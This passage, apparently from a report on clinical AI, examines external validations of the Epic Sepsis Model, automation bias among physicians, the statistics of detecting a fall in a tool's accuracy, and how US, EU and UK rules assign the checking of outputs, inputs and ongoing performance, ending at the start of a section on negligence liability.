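The best-known case of a tool that performed much worse than its developer reported is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, fitted the model to 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 and released it in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found the 0.63 mentioned earlier. Their published counts imply this table:

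| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct. Its most useful alerts were for 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of these patients.

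Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, more suitable for a rapid response team than for ward staff, and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. It also said that doctors might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

The objection about the threshold is weak. The AUROC covers every threshold, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases than the 67% already missed. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) also reports that Michigan Medicine's operations committee chose the threshold, which was within the range Epic recommended. Epic's point about the 183 patients is fairer. Whether it is worth making 38 assessments to catch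 one late diagnosis depends on how long each takes and what else the staff could be doing.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had built the model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

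Kamran and colleagues tested the effect of this using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also left out scores recorded after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Less information is available early in a stay, so some decline was likely for any model. But much of the apparent accuracy seems to have come from patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

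These findings support testing a tool on a hospital's own patients before relying on it, but they do not show that the model declined over time. Results also varied widely between hospitals. The introduction to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the model, although differences in method explain some of that spread.

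Epic released a second version in August 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company began work on it in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it scored.

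| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flags that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better at every site than the first, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a threshold that works at one hospital can work badly at another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. A vendor update can also make a threshold unsuitable. Both versions give a score from 0 to 100, and Michigan used a threshold of 6 for the old one. Any hospital that switched versions and left the threshold at 6 would probably have received far more alerts than it intended.

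Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour from their analysis. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total.

The study also illustrates how a tool's own alerts can make it look more accurate. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics around the time the patient's organs began to fail. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so a flagged patient whose kidneys are failing from dehydration may be counted as a sepsis case and a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the share of patients counted as having sepsis after the new version was introduced. This makes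 a large distortion from the switch unlikely, but all four sites had already been using the old version, and its alerts could have inflated the count for years. The researchers describe the problem as widely recognised, with no standard solution.

### What doctors can learn from their own cases

Even a doctor who uses a tool every day is unlikely to notice when it gets worse. In the earlier screening example, 20 people in 1,000 have the disease. A tool misses two of them at 90% sensitivity and four at 80%. To notice the difference, a doctor would have to see 1,000 patients, learn about every missed case and recognise that four is too many. Some of the missed patients will receive their diagnosis months later at another hospital. AHRQ's warning about vigilance also applies here, since users have little reason to count errors when a tool is usually right.

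Doctors may also fail to learn from outcomes they do see. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, analysed the decisions of 223 physicians in two online experiments about an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

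| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

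In both experiments the physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat, and after 60 patients they still believed that the drug worked better in the group the AI had favoured. In the second experiment they also concluded that a useless drug worked. Vinas and colleagues asked about the AI's reliability only in the first experiment, and the average rating was 3.65 out of 5. Physicians' ratings didn't predict how closely they followed the labels, so asking staff whether they trust a tool may reveal little about how they use it.

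In both experiments, the ratings for the "highly sensitive" group are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported the recovery rate instead of working out what the drug added to it. That could explain why they thought a useless drug worked, but not why they rated the two groups differently.

Following the labels also left the physicians with less evidence about whether the drug worked. In the second experiment, they left an average of only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show reliably that patients recovered just as often without the drug. Clinicians who act on nearly every flag have the same difficulty judging whether the flags were right.

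The conditions were artificial. The physicians had no medical history, examination or knowledge of the disease to compare with the label, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been a sensible strategy. They also gave the physicians no reason to think that the AI was experimental. The physicians had to judge response to a treatment, not make a diagnosis. However, the task was much easier than practice in one respect, because every physician learned every outcome immediately.

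### Inputs, outputs and verified outcomes

Hospitals therefore need to measure a tool's performance. Staff can monitor the data that goes in, the results that come out, and how often those results are right.

| What staff compare | Who can do it | How soon it gives warning | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: ages, scanner models, units and missing results, against the data used to validate the tool | The hospital's data staff or the vendor, mostly with automatic checks | Hours to days | A new treatment that changes what normal-looking inputs mean |
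| Outputs: the share of patients flagged, average scores and rejected images | Data staff together with the department that uses the tool | Days to weeks | A fall in sensitivity when the disease is rare |
| Accuracy: outputs against biopsies, follow-up or expert review | Clinicians and quality staff | Months to years | Very recent changes, and disease that nobody has confirmed |

Checking a tool's inputs gives the fastest warning but also many false alarms, because the tool may still work well on images from a new scanner. A warning is a reason to check accuracy sooner, but it rarely justifies switching the tool off.

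Checks on outputs work well for some faults and not at all for others. Suppose the screening tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads scans from 500 people a week. It should flag about 58 of them, and the weekly count will almost never fall outside the range 37 to 79 by chance. If a scanner upgrade doubled the rate of false alarms, the tool would flag about 107 people and the hospital would notice within a week. But if sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the expected count would drop only to 57. The hospital couldn't detect that by counting flags, because so few of them come from people with the disease.

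Only verified outcomes can reveal such a fall, and they are easy to misread. Suppose the tool finds 16 of the 20 cases in 1,000 people. Doctors order a biopsy for everyone it flags, so they confirm all 16. Of the four people it missed, only one returns with symptoms before the hospital does its audit. The hospital therefore calculates a sensitivity of 94% (16 of 17 known cases), when the true figure is 80% (16 of 20). To avoid this error, it also has to follow up some of the people the tool did not flag. That is expensive, because a random sample of 100 such people would contain, on average, fewer than one missed case.

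### How many cases it takes

Even with perfect follow-up, a hospital needs a good many cases to tell a real decline from bad luck. Let p₀ be the expected sensitivity and p₁ the lower value it wants to be able to detect. The number of verified cases of disease required is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

Setting z_α at 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z_β at 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the calculation is

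$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.3 + 0.842 \times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to test about 3,450 people to include 69 who have it. A tool that still had 90% sensitivity would miss about seven of the 69, and one at 80% would miss about 14. The formula is an approximation. Because misses can only be counted in whole numbers, the nearest workable rule is to investigate after 12 misses, which would detect the fall in sensitivity about 75% of the time.

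| Fall in sensitivity | Cases needed | Patients at 2% prevalence | Patients at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 3,450 | 345 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 12,650 | 1,265 |

A large screening centre that sees 1,000 people a month would have its answer in about three and a half months, but a small hospital that sees 100 a month would wait almost three years. By then the vendor may well have replaced the model. Testing more often doesn't solve this, because false alarms add up. A hospital that ran a separate test every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would have a 46% chance of at least one within a year.

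Small hospitals can pool their data with others or rely on the vendor to do so. Pooling gives an answer sooner, but it can hide a local failure. If ten hospitals contribute equal numbers of cases and sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% at one of them, the pooled figure falls only to 86%. That hospital might have an unusual scanner or the sickest patients, in which case its own checks on inputs would be the most likely way to discover the problem.

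A hospital of any size can also keep a set of old scans with confirmed diagnoses and run them through the tool after every update. Sixty-nine confirmed cases may take years to collect, but the software can read them in an hour. This test shows whether the new version reads those scans less accurately than the previous one, but not whether either version works on scans from a new scanner or different patients, since the stored scans predate those changes.

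### Tools without a single correct answer

An LLM's output is harder to monitor because two different summaries of the same record can both be acceptable. Sensitivity is undefined until someone decides which facts a summary should contain. The output may also differ from one run to the next, and the tool can change in more ways than a conventional model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the underlying model, the prompts, the search strategy and the safety filters among the parts that can change. Many products run on another company's model, and Mondaq notes that this makes it hard to attribute an error to the device itself.

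The equivalent of the stored scans is a fixed set of test cases, each with a list of facts that the answer must include and statements it must not make. Staff can run every case several times after each update, and at regular intervals even if the vendor has announced no update. A sudden change will show up within hours. But the lists cover only errors that someone thought of. When Farrow and colleagues inserted a wrong dose, rubrics written by clinicians often failed to detect it.

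Clinicians can also compare a sample of real outputs with their sources. The sample can be fairly small if the error is common. Asgari and colleagues found unsupported content in about 1.5% of the sentences in AI-drafted notes. By the formula above, a reviewer could detect a doubling of that rate by checking about 525 sentences, or 18 notes of 30 sentences each. The real number would be higher because errors cluster in certain notes and reviewers disagree about what counts as an error. The check also requires a recording or transcript, which a hospital won't have if its software deletes the audio. Omissions take longer to find because the reviewer has to read the whole source.

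The rate at which clinicians edit or reject the drafts is the easiest measure to collect, because the software can count it automatically, but it is also the hardest to interpret. If doctors edited 40% of drafts in March and 20% in September, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them carefully.

### What hospitals and regulators do in practice

Health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, who cite a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Hospitals can also be slow to replace a tool after others have tested it. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the second version of its sepsis tool, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using that version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

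Incident reports and device recalls catch some faults. Staff file reports after noticing that something went wrong, and manufacturers recall devices after identifying a defect, so both work best for conspicuous failures, such as a score that assigns everyone kidney failure. They are poor at detecting gradual decline. In the sample-size example, a tool whose sensitivity had fallen to 80% would miss about seven more people than expected among 3,450. Each case would look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and Karraz and Shahin argue that the record of such a case may not mention the software. A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a tool is working well.

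The FDA has asked how to improve checks on AI tools in use but has not settled on an answer. In a 2025 request for comment, it invited manufacturers, hospitals and others to describe the measures they use, what prompts them to investigate, and how they balance automatic monitoring against expert review. It was particularly interested in methods already used on a large scale. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the FDA stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance.

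In August 2026 the FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI, which describes several possible approaches to monitoring in proportion to risk, according to the agency's press release (FDA, 2026). The paper doesn't appear to be a formal response to the earlier request. It drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*.

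Mondaq reports that the FDA is considering an idea in the paper, which is whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful tools to patients sooner, and it makes some sense for LLMs, which nobody can test on every possible question. But it would shift part of the testing to hospitals, and small hospitals would take years to detect a fall of ten percentage points. The plan could work only if manufacturers or regulators combined results from many hospitals and also checked each hospital's results separately.

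Private bodies have gone further than the FDA in telling hospitals what to do. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025), which accredits hospitals, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit founded by clinicians, and the two released guidance in September. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems among the guidance's seven elements, and ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* adds that it recommends local validation. The guidance covers the right subjects, but Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* points out that it gives few specifics on how hospitals should apply its principles. It is also non-binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission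 and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

The details were to come in a series of playbooks, which the coalition released in 2026. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification recognises hospitals that can demonstrate governance, safeguards and monitoring processes. Hospitals that already have data staff will find this easiest, so the certificate may go mainly to those that need the least help. A certified hospital has a process for monitoring its tools, but the tools may still be inaccurate. A small hospital could follow such a process and still see too few cases to know whether its nodule detector had got worse.

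## What do laws and professional rules require of clinicians and hospitals?

A hospital can ignore the Joint Commission's guidance on AI without breaking any law. Other rules do bind hospitals, clinicians or the makers of diagnostic software. Device law governs what a maker may sell, civil rights law forbids discrimination, and professional rules let a medical board discipline a doctor. Only some of these rules require anyone to check a tool's output or the data behind it, or to keep measuring the tool's accuracy.

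### The FDA's independent-review test

US law exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final guidance. Software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
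2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when she makes a decision about a patient.

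Nodule detectors and retinal screening tools can't qualify, however well they explain themselves, because they analyse images. An LLM that reads notes and blood results might. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the full text, includes pairs of examples that show where the FDA draws the line:

| Software the FDA doesn't intend to regulate as a device | Similar software it still oversees |
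|---|---|
| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report, with a diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |

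Strictly, software that gives one specific answer doesn't count as offering recommendations, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The maker will usually be the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is a little worrying for LLMs, which have done badly at listing alternative diagnoses.

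To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that makers state who should use the software and for which patients, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that they list the data the software needs and the quality those data must have, and that the output flag any missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data. These warnings would help because clinicians find such data problems hard to spot, but they are only recommended, and makers may satisfy the law in another way.

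The FDA does not think doctors can independently review software's advice on critical, time-sensitive decisions, because they are unlikely to have time. It cites automation bias, which can lead doctors to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. According to a National Law Review analysis, the FDA has removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed the condition on recommendations, one of those software must meet to avoid being classed as a medical device. The FDA now considers urgency mainly when it asks whether doctors can review the advice independently. A sepsis alert would therefore probably still be a medical device.

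Software qualifies under the test if its design and labelling enable a doctor to check the basis of its advice, but the test doesn't require her to do so. If the software is an LLM, she can read the guideline it cites and a summary of its validation, but the reasoning it writes out may not be the real basis of its advice.

The exemption also limits what hospitals must report after an error. Federal rules require hospitals to tell the manufacturer if a device may have contributed to a patient's serious injury, and to also tell the FDA if the patient died. This duty doesn't cover exempt software, and it doesn't apply to doctors' offices.

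### Discrimination, and who knows what a tool uses

A US civil rights rule, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits healthcare organisations from discriminating through their use of "patient care decision support tools" (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). It applies to any health programme that receives financial assistance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes most hospitals and many doctors' practices. The tools don't have to be AI, or even software, so a paper chart that adjusts a kidney test for race also counts.

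The organisation must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A large hospital has many such tools because so many risk scores use age. This duty might not cover an X-ray tool that receives only the image, even if the tool misses more disease in women than in men. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that tool, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the problem.

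All three duties are in force. The general ban took effect on 5 July 2024 and the other two duties on 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) notice of the decision does not list 92.210 among the affected provisions. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the remaining protections.

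The rule is about fairness, so a tool that performs equally badly for everyone doesn't violate it.

To comply, a hospital has to know what data each tool uses, and a second federal rule used to help with this. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for electronic health records, finalised its HTI-1 rule in December 2023. The rule required developers of certified software to tell users about their decision support tools. Healthcare Dive reported that this included how to use a tool, its known risks and how the developer maintained it. Developers also had to disclose whether a tool used characteristics such as race or sex.

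ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, repeals those requirements with effect from 28 December. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), it also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools under the certification programme. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the rule also removes an annual review requirement.

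One of ONC's reasons was that developers reported most clinical users had not engaged with the information. That is believable, since few doctors would read a technical summary between patients. But developers bear the cost of the requirements, and the people who choose and monitor a hospital's software are the most likely to need the information. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements.

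Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review those agreements, because many capabilities will now depend on contracts and market expectations. A large health system may well get the information, but a small clinic has less bargaining power. Makers that want the FDA's exemption still have a reason to describe their inputs, so the information won't disappear altogether. Hospitals have the same duty under 92.210 as before, but they have lost one of the easier ways to meet it.

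### Texas and the duty to review

Some states regulate the clinician's own conduct. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits the use, and they review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI.

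The state can seek civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. After three violations, a regulator can suspend or revoke a licence. A second state law, House Bill 149, also requires health care providers to inform patients about AI, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

Texas goes further than the FDA's test by requiring a doctor to carry out a review, not just be able to. But the duty applies to AI-created records, so a doctor who reads an AI-drafted note from start to finish may have complied even if she never compares it with the laboratory results or notices that it omits the patient's weight loss. It is also unclear how the duty applies when a nodule detector marks nothing, because there may be no record to review.

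The Texas law barely addresses inputs, but it does direct state agencies to ensure that any algorithm in a health record that assists with treatment decisions includes the patient's biological sex. Under the federal rule, 92.210, hospitals must look for discrimination in tools that use certain inputs, including sex. The two rules don't conflict, but complying with the Texas requirement will increase the number of tools that hospitals must check under the federal rule.

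### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) comes closest to assigning all three tasks: checking the output, checking the input and monitoring. It distinguishes the provider, usually the maker, from the deployer, usually the hospital or practice using the system. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic software needs such an assessment.

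Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. The maker must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, though, since training in AI did not protect the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

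Article 26 binds the hospital. It must:

- use the system according to the maker's instructions;
- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls those data;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities if it may present a risk;
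- keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, if it controls them.

The American rules have no equivalent to the duty over input data. A hospital controls much of what an image tool receives, because it chooses the scanners and decides how staff take images. If it regularly sent portable X-rays of patients lying down to software validated only on standing patients, it would struggle to argue that the data were relevant. However, "representative" describes a group of patients better than a single file, and the article doesn't specifically require anyone to confirm that each scan belongs to the right person. A hospital might also claim that it has little control over the data if the vendor's software collects them from the record automatically.

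Neither article applies to diagnostic devices yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives two postponed dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Emergency triage software may therefore have to comply in 2027, even if it is also a medical device.

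A tool already on the market by the relevant date falls under these duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. The duties could also change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating most AI in medical devices through medical device law rather than directly through the AI Act.

Until then, hospitals and makers work under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Makers must evaluate the clinical evidence, provide instructions, monitor the device's performance after sale and report serious incidents. An independent body must also certify most diagnostic software. The regulation requires member states to encourage health professionals to report serious incidents, but it doesn't itself oblige a doctor to check an output or a hospital to measure accuracy,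 though national law may.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so clinicians and hospitals have to work from general rules. All doctors licensed by the General Medical Council (GMC) must follow its *Good medical practice*, whose current edition took effect in January 2024. It requires them to assess a patient's condition adequately, work within their competence and keep clear records. The GMC advises that these standards still apply when doctors use AI, and that doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make with it.

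This standard covers more than the Texas duty. A doctor who relies on an LLM's diagnosis instead of doing an examination the patient needs has fallen short, even if the diagnosis is right and she read all of it. But the standard is vague, and a doctor can't tell from it how thoroughly to check a routine output.

In England, the NHS has safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Under DCB0160, a hospital must appoint a clinician as safety officer, keep a log of hazards and explain in a written safety case why the system is acceptably safe. It must reassess this when the system changes. Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, clinicians should review a draft before acting on it.

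The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, and its rules mostly apply to manufacturers. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices sold in Great Britain, and they must report serious incidents within 15 days. Hospital staff can report faults through the MHRA's voluntary Yellow Card scheme, but *Good medical practice* requires doctors to report incidents in which a medical device, including software, puts a patient at risk.

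### What professional bodies expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. Its 2024 position, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds physicians responsible for how they use AI and treats failing to apply human judgement to an output as a breach of professional duty. It says doctors who follow an AI recommendation should be prepared to justify it with evidence, and those who depart from it should document their reasons.

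The FSMB's position binds a doctor only if her state board adopts it, although boards can already discipline careless practice. It requires her to write something down if she disagrees with the AI's output, but only to be ready with an explanation if she agrees. On a busy day this favours agreement, which is the wrong incentive if the aim is to make her think about the output. Having doctors record a provisional view in every case would avoid this.

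The AMA has focused more on what others should do. In June 2026 its House of Delegates adopted a policy on decision support, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. The association will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for how tools cite evidence and how makers validate and explain them. It will also campaign for comprehensive annual audits, and further audits after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines.

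The triggers are sensible because they would prompt an audit after a vendor's update or when a recommendation is outdated. They don't include changes in the hospital's own patients or equipment, so a hospital could install a new scanner and not audit the tool until the annual review. For now, the policy commits the AMA to campaign for audits but doesn't require any hospital to conduct one.

In October 2026 the AMA released a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence instead of only giving advice. Kallur, co-author of a summary for the National Law Review, describes four questions that it poses:

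- What clinical function does the AI perform?
- What evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, and under whose oversight?
- Who is accountable for the risks and outcomes?

The AMA's guidance, which is also voluntary, asks organisations to keep reassessing the evidence for an AI system and what it is allowed to do, so that it could lose permission to act if its performance declined. The guidance's most useful idea is to assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The FSMB's 2024 position puts most of the responsibility on the doctor, who often knows little about how the maker trained the software and cannot change it. Under the AMA's approach, the doctor would answer for ignoring a blood result that contradicted the AI, the hospital for sending unsuitable images and the maker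 for a defect in an update.

The two organisations have since worked together on the subject. On 12 November 2026 they released the proceedings of a joint forum, whose announcement, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026), names modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce as its themes. Proceedings don't bind state boards either. (Negligence law is a separate matter, as is the liability policy that the AMA adopted three days earlier, reported in NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.)

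### Who has to check what

| Rule and status | Checking the output | Checking the input | Monitoring over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption (US, in force) | Maker enables review; nobody has to carry it out | Maker should describe the data needed and flag gaps | Nobody |
| 45 CFR 92.210 (US, in force) | Nobody | Hospital identifies tools that use race, sex, age and similar data | Hospital, for discrimination only |
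| S.B. 1188 (Texas, in force) | Clinician reviews AI-created records | Nobody, apart from the requirement on biological sex | Nobody |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU, August 2028 for devices) | Maker enables oversight; hospital assigns trained people | Hospital, for data it controls | Hospital, following the maker's instructions |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU, in force) | Maker provides instructions | Maker provides instructions | Maker |
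| *Good medical practice* (UK, in force) | Doctor, as part of assessing the patient | Doctor, as part of assessing the patient | Doctor reports incidents |
| DCB0160 (England, in force) | Hospital manages the risk | Hospital manages the risk | Hospital updates its safety case |
| FSMB position (US, advisory) | Doctor applies judgement and can justify the decision | Nobody specifically | Nobody specifically |
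| AMA policy and framework (US, advisory) | According to each party's authority and control | According to each party's authority and control | Audits and reassessment |

The rules most often require checks on the AI's output, usually by the clinician, and are less consistent in requiring anyone to monitor the tool's performance. Suppose a scanner upgrade reduces a nodule detector's sensitivity from 90% to 80% in every patient group. Radiologists in Texas could comply with the law by reviewing every AI-created record and still not notice the drop. The hospital's duty under 92.210 would not help, because no group is worse off than another. The maker has to report serious injuries it learns about, but it will learn of them only if someone connects a missed cancer with the software.

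An English hospital would have a better chance of finding the fault, since the upgrade should probably prompt it to revisit its safety case. But DCB0160 doesn't specify how many scans the hospital should test or how accurate the tool must remain. In the EU, Article 26 will require the hospital to monitor the tool according to the maker's instructions. The hospital might discover the fall in accuracy if those instructions recommend a yearly test on confirmed cases, but probably won't if they only call for staff to report obvious malfunctions.

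The rules also only partly assign responsibility for checking the input. Hospitals have general procedures for identifying patients, but none of the AI rules in the table specifically requires anyone to confirm that the right scan reached the model before it produced a report. Software could compare the name in the image file with the name in the request far more reliably than a tired doctor. A hospital that wants this check must ask for it when it buys the software.

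The largest gap in these rules is doctors' use of general-purpose LLMs on their own initiative. If a company doesn't market its chatbot for diagnosis, medical device law generally doesn't apply to it in the US, the EU or the UK. The hospital may not know that a doctor uses it. Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that adapts a general model for diagnosis can become its provider and take on the maker's duties, but it is much less clear how the Act applies when a single doctor asks a chatbot a question. Her professional duties still apply, so she has to check both the answer and the information she entered, but she has no practical way to measure how often the model is wrong about patients like hers.

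## Who is held responsible when a wrong output is followed or a correct one overridden?

Breaking one of these rules can lead to a fine or the loss of a licence, but an injured patient who wants compensation usually has to sue for negligence. He must prove that the clinician owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises as damage. Doctors owe a duty to everyone they treat, so disputes over AI will mostly concern breach and causation.

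A doctor breaches her duty if she falls below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. A bad outcome doesn't prove a breach. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains how English courts apply this standard. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered serious injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. His claim failed because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that lacks one. American law varies by state, but courts there also rely mostly on expert witnesses to establish what competent doctors do, and a jury often decides whether the defendant met that standard.

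Some claims fail even when the doctor was careless, because the patient can't prove that the carelessness caused the injury. In England, the patient has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented it. If a radiologist carelessly misses a lung cancer and the delay lowers the patient's chance of a cure from 40% to 20%, his claim for the lost cure fails, because the cancer would probably have killed him anyway. If the chance had fallen from 60% to 20%, he could receive full damages. Courts in some American states instead award part of the damages for a lost chance.

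Courts have published hardly any judgments that apply these principles to diagnostic AI. One reason, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, is that most malpractice claims settle privately and the others take years. Berz therefore has to argue from cases on other subjects, including factory-style noise on a ship and a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy found in 1722. Lawyers can only predict how a court would treat most disputes over AI.

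### Four possible cases

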